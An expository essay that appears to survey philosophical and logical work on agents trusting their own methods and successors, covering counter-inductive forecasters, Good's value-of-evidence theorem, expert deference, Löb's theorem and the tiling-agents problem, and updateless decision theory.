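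When every observation so far has been the same, the only immodest method in the class is λ = 0, which uses the raw frequency as its estimate. If the first digit is a 1, this method assigns probability 1 to the next digit being a 1. Lewis finds this plainly unreasonable. He still requires immodesty, but proposes widening the class of methods, measuring accuracy differently, or both.

Carnap's family excludes the counter-inductive program by construction. Evenly spread imaginary observations can pull a forecast from 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so no value of λ yields the program's forecast of 0.11. Lewis's condition wouldn't exclude it, since by the program's own Brier estimate no rival does better on the next digit.

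*How to disagree about how to disagree* (Elga, 2007) gives a further reason for a method to rank itself first. Suppose a magazine tells its readers to buy only toaster X, but also to follow another magazine that says to buy only toaster Y. Readers can't do both. A rule for forming beliefs that recommends a rival rule gives incoherent advice in the same way.

Elga directs this argument at *conciliatory* views of disagreement, on which you should move towards the opinion of a trusted adviser who has all your evidence and disagrees with you. If the adviser rejects conciliation, a fully conciliatory view requires you to move towards rejecting it too. Elga concludes that a defensible view has to make an exception for disputes about how to respond to disagreement.

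Littlejohn, in *Should we be dogmatically conciliatory?*, replies that it isn't clear that such views call for their own rejection, or what it would show about their coherence if they did. If conciliation is right, it may be right to be dogmatic about it. Gausselin (2024), in *Conciliationism and the Peer-undermining Problem*, has since raised a similar objection meant to avoid most of the replies to Elga's.

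Elga's point about the toasters seems right whether or not conciliation is. But it requires only consistency, and the counter-inductive program fully meets that requirement.

### What free evidence repairs

People usually find their mistakes by looking at more evidence, and there is a theorem that explains why an agent should want more evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem's history. In 1957 the philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why someone betting on a racehorse should prefer a probability based on everything she knows to one based only on the jockey, if both are correct relative to their evidence. The statistician I. J. Good answered in 1967 by proving the theorem in a three-page note.

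Suppose an agent can choose an act now, or first make a free observation and then choose. Let f(j, k) be the probability of observing k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given k. An agent that chooses now must pick the same act whatever k is, so the best it can expect is maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). An agent that looks first can pick the best act for each k, so it expects Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). The second value can't be smaller, because an agent that has looked can still choose the act it would have chosen without looking. It is larger if some observation would make a different act better.

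Suppose our two programs can bet on the next digit from a new machine, winning $1 if they are right and losing $1 if they are wrong. With no data, both assign equal probabilities to one and zero, so they expect to break even. If they can observe one digit before betting, the ordinary program will bet that the next digit is the same, and the counter-inductive program will bet that it is different. Each assigns its own bet a 2/3 probability of winning. Both therefore expect to gain 33 cents by observing a digit first, so both do.

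If this machine also prints ones 90% of the time, two successive digits match 82% of the time. On average, the ordinary program makes 64 cents per bet, and the counter-inductive program loses 64 cents when it could have broken even by tossing a coin.

Good's theorem therefore holds for both programs, but it concerns only their expected gains, calculated from their own probabilities. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician whose 1931 paper anticipated Good's, distinguished expected gains from actual ones. As Torsell explains, one of her arguments shows that a better-informed bettor actually gains at least as much as a less-informed one, but it assumes that the bettor's probabilities match the actual frequencies. Her other argument drops that assumption and shows only that expected gains are higher by the bettor's own probabilities.

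Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* identifies other assumptions in the proof. One is that observing something doesn't change it. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello violates this assumption by lighting a match to check that it is dry, which uses up the match. The proof also assumes that the agent is certain it will update properly and then choose the best act. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" in her brain to make her update on the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, which gives her good reason to refuse free evidence.

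The prisoner can see her problem because her present opinion of what the evidence would mean differs from the opinion she will act on later. The counter-inductive program has no such mismatch, because it treats a one as making further ones less likely both before and after it sees one. Its updating is correct in the strict sense, since it moves to exactly the probability it had assigned in advance to that case, but the probabilities it started with are wrong.

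Good's theorem also holds only with the right decision rule. In a version of Newcomb's problem that Skyrms describes, the player may look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is just as accurate about people who look. An EDT agent presumably refuses to look, because it knows that it would then take both boxes whatever it saw, which would be evidence that the opaque box is empty.

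Evidence corrects some mistaken beliefs but doesn't change how a program learns from it. Suppose an ordinary forecaster starts out convinced that ones are rare, as firmly as if it had already seen eight extra zeros. After 90 ones in 100 digits, it gives a probability of 0.83 that the next digit is a one. After 900 in 1,000 it gives 0.89, close to the observed frequency of 0.9. Over the same digits, the counter-inductive program's probability falls from 0.108 to 0.101, slightly further from that frequency.

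### Letting someone else decide

The Brier argument compares a forecaster's own probability with a number the forecaster already knows, so it doesn't rule out deferring to an expert whose opinion the forecaster hasn't heard yet. Suppose you think A and B are equally likely, and you know an expert who is 90% confident of A if A is true and 80% confident of B if B is true. You expect a Brier penalty of 0.25 for your own forecast of A and 0.025 for the expert's, so you should be glad to let the expert bet for you.

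Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, propose that deferring to someone *is* preferring to let that person's probabilities settle any decision you might face. They compare it to giving the person power of attorney. They prove that you have this preference exactly when you meet a condition they call *total trust*: for every quantity X and every number t,

your estimate of X, given that the expert's estimate is at least t, is itself at least t.

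The condition has to cover every quantity, not just the probabilities of events. Dorst and colleagues give a case with three possible states of the world, in which you trust the expert about the probability of every event, even conditionally on other events. Yet in all three states the expert would accept a bet that pays 29, −3 or −13 depending on the state. You expect to lose 0.26 on that bet, so you wouldn't want the expert to decide for you.

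They also prove that totally trusting someone's estimate of a quantity is equivalent to expecting it to be at least as accurate as your own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Expecting a better Brier score isn't enough. In another of their examples, you expect the expert to have the better Brier score on every proposition but still don't totally trust the expert.

By this test, the counter-inductive program doesn't trust the ordinary one. Let X be 1 if the next digit is a one and 0 otherwise. Given that the ordinary program's estimate of X is at least 0.89, the counter-inductive program's own estimate is 0.11, so it would rather bet against the ordinary program than let it decide.

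The program would still fully trust a spy who had seen the next digit, and it would hand its decisions to a copy of itself that had watched the machine for longer. (Logical inductors, idealised reasoners that learn about mathematics, similarly come to trust their own later estimates.) The program can therefore approve of better-informed successors round after round, all of them counter-inductive.

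### Judging a mind with that same mind

Yudkowsky accepts that his reasoning is circular. He expects the future to resemble the past because that expectation has usually worked. He defends examining this principle with all the intelligence he has, even though that intelligence relies on it. "What else could I possibly use?" he asks. Deferring to a computer program instead would also be his own decision.

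He doesn't think this justifies every claim that supports itself. Someone could write on a sheet of paper that everything on it is true and that a helium atom weighs 20 grams, but nobody has a plausible explanation of how the paper came to match the atom. There is such an explanation for brains, since natural selection would quickly have eliminated creatures that expected the opposite of whatever usually happened.

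The counter-inductive program can ask the same questions about itself. It finds that its method has often failed, and concludes that the method is unlikely to fail next time. Yudkowsky gives such minds the reply "Because it's never worked for us before!" The program also finds that selection eliminated minds of its kind, and concludes that they should do well from now on. It can follow Yudkowsky's advice to question everything and hold nothing back, and still be reassured that its method is sound.

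Yudkowsky concedes much of this, including that most randomly generated minds would still be wrong after becoming self-consistent. He answers that natural selection, not chance, produced human minds. That answer will satisfy only someone who already learns from experience in the ordinary way. His position still seems right as advice, because people have only their own minds to use, but it doesn't distinguish good learners from bad ones.

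The advice works better for people because they don't rely on a single rule. Yudkowsky's example is religious believers who lose their faith without first emptying their minds and starting again. While they still believe, they notice that their prayers go unanswered, or that the God who speaks in their hearts can't tell them the hundredth digit of pi, and this bothers them.

A very small doubt would do the same for the counter-inductive program. Suppose that after the hundredth digit it assigned a one-in-a-million probability to the hypothesis that the ordinary program's probabilities were correct. Each further 1 would multiply the odds of that hypothesis by more than 8, and each 0 would divide them by about the same factor. Nine more 1s and a 0 would raise the odds more than twenty-million-fold, to better than 20 to 1.

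The program won't adopt the doubt for nothing, because it estimates that any forecast but its own would score worse. But it also estimates that the doubt would add less than a millionth of a penalty point over its entire future. If it gives more weight to a cent than to that penalty, anyone could pay it a cent to accept the doubt, and ten seconds of printing would then probably be enough to change its forecasts.

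## An agent that acts only on proof must approve its successor

The counter-inductive program keeps approving bad successors because it relies on its own forecasts. A more cautious agent might ignore forecasts and approve a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe.

A forum post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, turns this idea into a toy problem. A computer program X has to answer one of two questions: whether it would like some chocolate, or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor, given Y's source code. X is a *winner* if it says yes to chocolate, and so does every program it would accept, every program those programs would accept, and so on without end; otherwise, it is a *loser*.

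An unambitious program can win easily by saying yes to chocolate and turning down every successor. It can also accept exact copies of itself and no other successor, but then it has to turn down a version that only corrects a typo in a comment. A more useful program, the *certifier*, would say yes to chocolate and to any Y that it can prove to be a winner. In the post, it can consult an oracle that reports whether a proof exists, so it never has to search for one. The certifier is a winner, but it says no to an exact copy of itself.

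### What a formal system can't prove about itself

A *formal system* consists of starting statements, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. A *proof* is a list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it mechanically. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. An inconsistent system proves every statement, because any statement follows from a contradiction by the ordinary rules of logic. A system is *sound* if everything it proves is true.

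The certifier uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard system for reasoning about whole numbers. PA can also express facts about programs and proofs, because both can be coded as numbers.

Mathematicians generally believe that PA is sound. One might therefore expect PA to prove, for any statement P, that if PA proves P then P is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it can't, except where this is no help. *Löb's theorem* applies to any system S that contains a modest amount of arithmetic:

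If S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P.

So S can prove "if S proves P, then P" only if it can prove P. To see why, suppose S proves that conditional. We can use a technique of Kurt Gödel's to write a sentence L that is equivalent to "if S proves L, then P".

1. Suppose S proves L. Then S can also prove *that* it proves L, by checking the proof line by line. Putting this together with L, it proves P.
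2. The reasoning in step 1 is simple enough for S to carry out, so S proves "if S proves L, then S proves P".
3. S also proves "if S proves P, then P", by assumption. Joining the two gives "if S proves L, then P".
4. But that is L. So S proves L and, by step 1, it proves P.

Now let P be 0 = 1. "If S proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" means that S is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if S proves this, it also proves 0 = 1. A consistent system therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

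The certifier rejects its copy because PA can't prove that the certifier is a winner. Suppose it could, and let N be a program that says no to chocolate. No winner accepts N, so PA could prove that the certifier rejects N. But the certifier rejects N only if PA has no proof that N is a winner, so PA would have proved that there is something it can't prove. Since an inconsistent system proves everything, PA would then have proved its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

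### Asking for less than a certificate

The certifier may be too strict. A program X could instead accept Y whenever PA proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". This program accepts its own copy, because "if X is a winner, then X is a winner" is trivial to prove.

Unfortunately, X also accepts every other program. Take any program Y, and let Q be the statement "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". Suppose PA proves Q, so that X accepts Y. If Y is a winner, Q is true. If Y is a loser, then X is a loser for accepting it, and Q is true because its "if" part is false. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves Q, then Q". By Löb's theorem, PA proves Q, so X accepts Y even if Y is a loser.

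The post repairs this by counting the steps a program takes to lose. A program loses in one step if it rejects chocolate, in two steps if it accepts a program that rejects chocolate, and so on. The repaired X accepts chocolate, and it accepts Y if PA proves that Y can't lose in fewer steps than X. X can't lose in one step, so nothing it accepts can lose in one step either. X therefore can't lose in two steps, so nothing it accepts can lose in two, and so on for any number of steps. X accepts its own copy and every program that the certifier accepts. It no longer accepts N, because PA proves that N loses in one step and X doesn't.

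The argument that X never loses assumes that PA is sound, an assumption that has to come from outside PA. PA can't prove that the repaired program is a winner, for the same reason as before. The program avoids this problem because its rule only requires it to check that a handover brings it no closer to losing.

A correspondent of the author suggested that X accept Y if PA proves that Y says yes to chocolate and accepts only programs that X accepts. This also works, but no successor can then add to the list of acceptable programs. An agent that discovered a better way to check programs couldn't use it to approve anything new.

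### An agent with more to do

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) studies an agent with a wider choice of actions. The agent has a *fallback*, which is a safe default such as doing nothing, and a *suggester*, a clever component that its designers don't fully trust. The suggester proposes an action together with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof, takes the action if the proof is valid, and otherwise uses the fallback.

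Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design, with a faster suggester. The parent can't foresee what the successor will do. It can prove that the successor will either use its fallback, which is harmless, or take an action that comes with a valid proof. But then it has to get from "the successor has a proof that this action is good enough" to "this action is good enough". If parent and successor use the same system, Löb's theorem allows that step only when the parent can already prove that *every* action open to the successor is good enough. In other words, the successor's fallback would have to be the worst thing it could do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, named this difficulty the *Löbian obstacle*. (Fallenstein and Soares find that it also affects the Gödel machine, a well-known design for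 a program that rewrites itself.)

The parent can assert P once it has checked a proof of P, but it can't check in advance every proof that the successor will use.

*A simple model of the loebstacle* uses a game to measure how much this distrust loses. Agents numbered from 0 take turns choosing to continue, quit or explode. Agent n earns 2⁻ⁿ by continuing, which passes the decision to the next agent. Quitting ends the game with no further payoff, and exploding ends it with a loss of 10. If everyone continues, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. Each agent goes through a list of claims such as "continuing earns at least 1", from the highest payoff to the lowest, and acts on the first one that PA proves.

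Suppose agent 1's list begins with "exploding pays at least 2". PA has no proof of that, so agent 1 would move on to the next claim, but agent 0 can't prove that it would. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, including this claim, and agent 1 would explode. Agent 0 can't rule that out. The highest total it can prove it will get by continuing is 1 − 10 = −9, so it quits and gets 0 instead of 2.

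If every agent's list begins with a claim about continuing that is slightly below the true payoff, they all continue. Suppose PA proves that they all continue. Then the first claim on each list is provable, so they do all continue. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves that they all continue. Whether these agents trust one another therefore depends on the order of their lists, which seems a poor basis for trust, as the post concludes.

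### Each successor a little weaker

An agent can use a stronger system to justify trusting a weaker one. Let T₀ be ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ with added axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ extend T₁ in the same way, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, and that successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agent uses T₀, and this method can't justify another rewrite.

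Starting at a higher level only delays the point where the levels run out. Mathematicians can define systems at infinite levels, which are higher than every finite level, but the agent still has to choose a particular lower level for its successor. Any descending sequence of levels ends after finitely many steps, even if it starts at an infinite level.

The successors also become worse at mathematics. In a game that logicians use as an example, a hero cuts heads off a branching hydra that grows new ones. For any given height, PA can prove that the hero always beats hydras of that height, but it can't prove that he beats hydras of *every* height. Adding axioms that PA's theorems are true makes this provable. So an agent that knows the hero always wins might rewrite itself to become more capable and end up with a successor that can't work this out.

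### The button that nobody presses

Giving the agent an axiom that its own system is trustworthy makes the system inconsistent, by Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the problem with an example that requires hardly any logic.

An agent wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. It can press the button now, or do nothing and face the same choice at the next step with its code unchanged. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, at the next step it will either press it or have found a proof that the button will get pressed anyway. It concludes that the button will get pressed in both cases, so it does nothing. The agent reasons the same way at every later step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*.

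Each version of the agent relies on the next one to make sure the button gets pressed. If there were a deadline, the last version would have to press it, and the earlier versions could count on that. Without a deadline, no version has to press it, so their confidence that it will be pressed is unfounded.

An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox. It can't conclude that the button will get pressed from the fact that its later self will have a proof of this, so it presses the button now. Its distrust of its later self's proofs prevents the paradox, and a repair that restores trust in successors can easily bring the paradox back.

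Part of the problem may be the agent's goal. A participant in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* suggests that agents would probably do well if very late events could make only a small difference to them. For example, if pressing the button at step t is worth 0.9ᵗ, each step of delay reduces the value by a tenth, so the agent has a reason to press at once. It is unclear whether people have such goals. The participant asks whether a wonderful civilisation that eventually dies could, if it lasted long enough, be almost as good as one that lasts for ever.

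### Repairs and their costs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff tried reversing the sequence of systems, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end. The simplest form of this fails because any proof in T₀ becomes a proof in T₁ when every subscript is raised by one. Since T₀ trusts T₁, it also trusts itself, which makes it inconsistent.

They block this move by having Tₙ trust Tₙ₊₁ only if n does not encode a proof that ZF, a slightly smaller version of the usual set theory, is inconsistent. A computer can check this condition for any particular n, and it presumably always holds. But to raise all the numbers, T₀ would need to prove that it holds for every n at once, which it can't do. The agent can now hand over to successors as often as it likes without their systems falling below a fixed strength.

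The drawback is that T₀ proves that ZF is inconsistent, which is almost certainly false. T₀ proves that a contradiction would follow if the condition held for every n, so it also proves that the condition fails for some n, which implies that ZF is inconsistent. Demski's *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* (2015), which reports on a workshop, adds that the construction is subject to the procrastination paradox.

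Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of sound systems, each of which proves that the next is consistent. If a system is consistent, its proofs of statements of the form "X holds at every step" can be trusted, so long as a computer can check each step. Suppose the successor's system wrongly proved that the agent never destroys the world. Then the agent would destroy the world at some particular step, and the system could prove this by computing that step, so it would be inconsistent. A parent that can prove the successor's system consistent can therefore believe such a proof without seeing it.

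The statement "Someone will press the button sooner or later" is different because no number of steps without a press can refute it. The parent therefore can't rely on a successor's proof of it and has to press the button itself. Demski lists a design called the Consistency Waterfall among those that avoid both the obstacle and the paradox. The tradeoff is that it trusts its successors only about what they avoid at every step, not about what they will eventually get done.

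The same idea extends further for an agent that discounts the future. Fallenstein and Soares show that if the world is computable, "this choice does at least as well as the fallback" can also be stated as a claim about every step, because the rewards still to come can never exceed the total of the remaining discount weights.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff propose another repair, *parametric polymorphism*, that lets parent and successor use the same system. It adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number, and an axiom that if κ is above 0, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1. If a successor takes only actions that it can prove safe for κ steps, the parent can conclude that they are safe for at least κ − 1 steps, provided κ isn't 0.

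The new axiom causes no contradiction for any value of κ. If κ is 0, the axiom is trivially true. If the axiom is true when κ is n, everything the system proves is true when κ is n, which is what the axiom means when κ is n + 1. An outsider can therefore see that κ could be arbitrarily large and that the agent stays safe for any number of steps. The agent can't see this, and it isn't clear what κ would mean to it.

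Demski's list also describes what these repairs leave unsolved. In the *notebook problem*, an agent proves a difficult theorem, runs short of memory and writes the theorem down. When it reads the note a week later, it concludes that a proof exists, because it knows that it writes down only what it has proved. But it can't conclude that the theorem is true, so it has to prove it again. The logician Nik Weaver proposed letting agents act on "P is provable" as they would on P. This solves the notebook problem but doesn't remove the original obstacle.

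An agent that watches a copy of itself work through a hard decision might also want to save time by adopting the copy's answer, but most of the designs don't allow this. A commenter doubted that they should, because if a perfect predictor told the agent that it was about to do something dreadful, the agent could infer that the act must be safe, since it does only safe things, and go ahead. Demski answered by requiring that the copy has worked through the decision itself.

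Some agents can't approve of their own continued operation. An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself today if it can't prove it will be safe tomorrow. Agents that move up an infinite sequence of systems avoid this problem, but only by rewriting themselves whenever they examine their own code. An agent with parametric polymorphism can approve an exact copy of itself. Yudkowsky was still not satisfied, because the agent's only reason to trust the copy is that it comes later in time.

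### A false axiom goes through

A full solution to the Löbian obstacle would let an agent trust a successor that is its equal in reasoning, but it wouldn't help the agent discover that one of its axioms is false.

Suppose a maintenance robot's axioms say that cable 7 is dead, when it is actually live. The robot has a valid proof that cutting cable 7 is safe. It designs a successor with the same axioms, which checks the proof and finds no error, and neither will the version after that. The robot aims to avoid accidents, so the axiom is a flaw by its own standard, yet each version preserves it. A robot that hadn't solved the problem of approving its successor would at least have hesitated to build one, though not because of the cable.

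Consistency is no protection either. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's upward sequence is consistent and can continue forever, even though every system in it proves that ZF is inconsistent.

The robot may be worse off if it does get evidence. If it adds its sensor readings to its axioms, a reading that cable 7 is live contradicts the axiom that it is dead. The robot can then prove every statement, including that any successor is safe. The designers could avoid this by having the robot treat both readings and axioms as probably true, but then it would be weighing evidence and no longer acting only on proof.

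### Is proof necessary?

Hardly anyone expects a real agent to act only on proof. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls such agents unlikely. It announced *Vingean Reflection* (2015), in which Fallenstein and Soares review the repairs. MIRI, a nonprofit, supported much of this work, including the review. Fallenstein and Soares use proofs because they know of no better formal model of abstract reasoning. A proof can cover all of a successor's actions without listing any of them.

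They also expect self-improving agents to use formal logic when they need to be very sure of something about a successor's code. Defenders of this view imagine a person who exists as a computer program and tries to become vastly more intelligent by making a billion small changes to her own mind. If each change had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting her values, she should expect about a thousand corruptions. To have a 99% chance of avoiding any corruption, she would need to reduce the risk to about one in a hundred billion per change. Careful human thought is nowhere near that reliable, and formal proof is the only known method that might be.

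Critics from software verification reply that human reasoning doesn't run into Löb's theorem, and that the case for studying the theorem rests on very abstract examples. Existing tools already prove useful facts about complicated programs. An agent can also choose changes that are easy to check, for instance by dividing the possible states of the world into a finite number of groups and proving that no path leads from the present group to a bad one. It could also require a proof of safety for every change.

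The defenders point out that the last proposal is the one they started with. The critic believes an agent built this way would be safe because he believes a change is safe if there is a proof that it's safe. The agent has to be able to reason this way too, because its designers can't examine the millionth version in detail. They have to rely on each version to check the next, and each version has to understand why this checking works.

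This account of where the obstacle comes from seems right, and it separates the obstacle from the better-known result that no program can correctly predict what every other program will do. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) considers how both kinds of limit affect certifying improvements. An agent can avoid unpredictable programs by choosing predictable ones, but the Löbian obstacle can stop it from approving even a change that leaves everything as it was.

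The argument from a billion changes assumes that nobody can undo a bad change, which weakens it. If later versions of the person found and reversed all but one in a thousand of the corruptions, she should expect to end up with only one. She would need near-certainty only about changes that could damage her ability or wish to find other corruptions. Designers could also keep the part that checks proposed changes fixed and let the rest of the agent improve. The agent would then never need to approve a new checker, but the designers would give up some possible improvements.

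Demski has since lost interest in the Löbian approach. Demski thinks results about agents that reason with probabilities are strong enough and rely on less suspicious devices. The suspicion seems fair, since nobody can interpret κ. Demski also finds expected value a better way to think about agents. Rather than demand a proof for every action, Demski would prove that a whole system has certain safety properties and see what happens when the assumptions are slightly off. But switching to probabilities isn't enough by itself. Fallenstein and Soares note that a probabilistic logic Christiano and colleagues designed to avoid the obstacle falls into almost the same procrastination paradox.

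*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) also replaces proof with a weaker requirement, approximate trust over a limited number of steps. It treats the obstacle as ruling out full certification of a successor.

### Where Löb's theorem helps

Löb's theorem can also create trust, as it did among the agents that all continued. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) studies programs that can read each other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. One of them, DupocBot(k), cooperates if it finds a proof of length at most k that its opponent will cooperate. It cooperates with its own copy when k is large enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. If there is a short enough proof that DupocBot cooperates with its copy, both programs find it and cooperate. The proof system can verify this implication, so by Andrew Critch's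 version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, such a proof exists.

Critch's theorem assumed that a system can confirm that a proof is valid with a second proof whose length is proportional to the first. The 2026 paper needs only a weaker bound, which it proves, that the length of the second proof is polynomial in the length of the first. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists a related open problem, which is to find how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem might need if the hypothesis has a proof of k symbols. An explicit polynomial answer would turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget", because designers could calculate how much searching their programs would have to do.

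The researcher James Payor has found a way to avoid Löb's theorem here. In his version, a program cooperates when it can prove that the others would cooperate if it did. This relies on what others call Payor's lemma, which Demski hopes can replace Löb's theorem in work on cooperation. The lemma states that if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, where □x means "the system proves x", then it proves x. The proof doesn't need a peculiar sentence like L. It starts from the fact that any x implies the weaker statement □x → x. A proof of x would therefore yield a proof of □x → x, so the system proves □x → □(□x → x). Combined with the assumption, that gives □x → x. The system can then prove □(□x → x) and, by the assumption again, x.

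Payor's *Working through a small tiling result* (2025) returns to the chocolate problem and gets a program to approve a copy of itself by having it prove that there *will be* safety proofs in the future, instead of proving directly that the future will be safe. Payor calls the method brittle and credits the idea to a comment from thirteen years earlier. The method avoids the obstacle because the program never has to infer from the existence of a proof that an action is safe. The people who run the program have to make that inference, which is justified only if the program's axioms are true.

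## An updateless agent decides whether to trust its later choices

An agent that weighs probabilities can approve a successor without proof. It still needs a decision rule that it will want to keep, and agents that follow CDT or EDT sometimes want a successor that follows a different rule. Wei Dai proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT) in 2009 to avoid this problem. A UDT agent already acts the way it would have committed to in advance, so it should not need to make commitments.

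The standard illustration is *counterfactual mugging*, a puzzle by Vladimir Nesov. Omega, a being who predicts people perfectly, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega asks the player for $10. On tails, Omega predicts whether she would have paid on heads, and gives her $100 if so. The player knows all this, and the coin has come up heads.

Under both CDT and EDT, she should keep her $10, because tails didn't happen and paying is a pure loss. Under UDT, she should pay, because before the toss a policy of paying was worth 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 100 = $45 on average, and refusing was worth nothing. The UDT player knows the coin shows heads but still rates her options with the probabilities she had before the toss. Demski and colleagues compare her to someone maximising the total welfare of her possible selves, where the self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who sees tails can have $100.

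If the coin lands heads with probability h, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, so she should pay whenever h is below 10/11.

In a variation, nobody knows the coin's bias, and every bias is equally likely. Omega first shows the player some demonstration tosses. Suppose all ten land heads. By Laplace's rule, the next toss has an 11/12 chance of heads, slightly above the threshold. Her best choice depends on how Omega decides whether to award the $100 after tails. If Omega considers only what she would have done after those ten heads, she should refuse to pay. But Omega might consider every set of tosses she could have seen, and award the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying. Ten heads come up 1 time in 11, so being willing to pay after them adds 1/11 to that chance. On average, this gains her $4.55 and costs her 83 cents, so she should pay. A UDT agent can therefore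 use evidence, and it does so when its original probabilities favour a policy of using it.

### One response at a time

Dai's first version, now called UDT 1.0, considers only the current observation. It uses the agent's original probabilities, its *prior*, to calculate the expected utility of each action a given "my response to this observation is a", and picks the action that scores highest. Dai soon noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

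In an example from Demski and colleagues, someone asks a UDT 1.0 agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. It knows these payoffs throughout.

Let r be the agent's probability that its other choice is red. Pressing red is worth 5r and pressing green is worth 10(1 − r), so red is better when r is above 2/3. At r = 0.8, red is worth $4 and green $2. The agent presses red both times and leaves with $5, and its low opinion of itself turns out to be correct. (If it couldn't tell the first choice from the second, it would know that both had to match, and it would press green.)

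This agent has a good reason to rewrite itself, because it would expect $10 instead of $4 if it could press green and also force its other response to be green. Dai's correction, UDT 1.1, rates whole policies, where a policy lists a response to every possible observation. The buttons allow four policies, and the best is to press green both times. So a UDT 1.0 agent can recognize this flaw using its own decision rule, and one round of self-modification repairs it.

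UDT 1.1 is impractical, however. With only 30 possible observations and two responses to each, it would have to compare about a billion policies. It also settles every later choice before making the first one, so its later selves have no thinking left to do. An agent that can't foresee its later choices has to reason more like UDT 1.0.

### Probability in place of proof

For any statement P, Löb's theorem turns an agent's general trust in its own proofs ("if I prove P, then P") into a proof of P. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilities. A weather forecaster can believe that it rains on 90% of the days for which she forecasts a 90% chance of rain, but this does not imply anything about whether it will rain tomorrow. The proof of Löb's theorem also relies on chaining steps together without losing certainty, and probabilistic reasoning can lose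 certainty at each step. If A has probability 0.9 and "if A, then B" has probability 0.9, the probability of B is only guaranteed to be at least 0.8.

Self-reference can still lead an agent into contradiction. Let G be the sentence "this agent gives G a probability below 1". An agent that knew its exact probability for G would contradict itself. If the probability were below 1, the agent would be certain that G is true, and if it were 1, the agent would be certain that G is false. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that an agent can avoid this if its knowledge of its own probabilities is very slightly imprecise. Whenever the agent's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two numbers, the agent is certain that the probability lies between them. It gives G a probability of 1 and is certain that this probability is above 0.999, above 0.999999 and so on, but it believes that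 the probability is slightly below 1.

Christiano's construction requires infinite computation, which no real machine has. Armstrong had removed an obstacle to self-trust but had not shown that any particular agent trusts itself. Demski and colleagues set out to prove that a UDT agent does.

### Three theorems

In their setting, a self-modifying action forces the agent to respond in a particular way to some other observation. Each such action has a harmless look-alike. For example, a robot may rewire itself with a soldering iron or only pretend to. A policy's *effective behaviour* is a policy that describes what the agent ends up doing. It replaces each self-modification with its look-alike and treats the forced responses as ordinary choices.

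The first theorem, about UDT 1.1, assumes *Policy Fairness*, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective behaviour. A policy that includes self-modification is then worth the same as one that does the same things without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, though in this theorem and the next two it may be indifferent. Demski and colleagues find the result unsatisfying because the agent chooses everything in a single calculation and never has to trust a later decision.

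The second theorem is about UDT 1.0 and adds an assumption called *Policy Coordination*. If a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of its responses must also look at least as good as the agent's own response when considered alone. The button example violates this, because pressing green both times is the better policy but a single green press looks worse than red. Suppose an agent that satisfies the assumption strictly preferred to modify itself. By Policy Fairness, its effective behaviour is as good overall as its actual policy. By Policy Coordination, the look-alike is then as good as the modification, so the preference wasn't strict. Demski and colleagues call the assumption "bold and unjustifiable", since it comes close to assuming that the agent thinks its own decisions are good.

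The third theorem makes a UDT 1.0 agent reason about how it will decide. Suppose a delivery robot chooses a battery in the morning and a road in the afternoon, and expects these payoffs:

| | Hill road | Valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Large battery | 10 | 8 |
| Small battery | 0 | 7 |

The robot could also take the large battery and rewire itself so that it has to take the valley road. The theorem assumes *Limited Self-Modification*, which means that a modification forces exactly one response to one other observation and can't force further modifications. The six-line proof compares the rewiring with the robot's ordinary options.

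1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire, given that the robot will take the valley road anyway. This is *Fine-Grained Fairness*. Both are worth 8.
2. That is no better than the best morning choice combined with the valley road, since pretending to rewire is one of the morning choices. The best is worth 8.
3. That is no better than the best combination of a morning choice and a road, which is worth 10.
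4. That is no better than the best morning choice combined with "whichever road belongs to the best combination". This is *Faith in Joint Argmax*.
5. The road in the best combination is also the road that rates highest when the robot considers the roads alone, so one description can replace the other. This is *Action Coordination*.
6. The robot is certain that it will choose its road by rating the roads alone, so adding "and I will take the road that rates highest" changes nothing. This is *Knowledge of Decision Procedure*. What remains is the value of the best ordinary morning choice.

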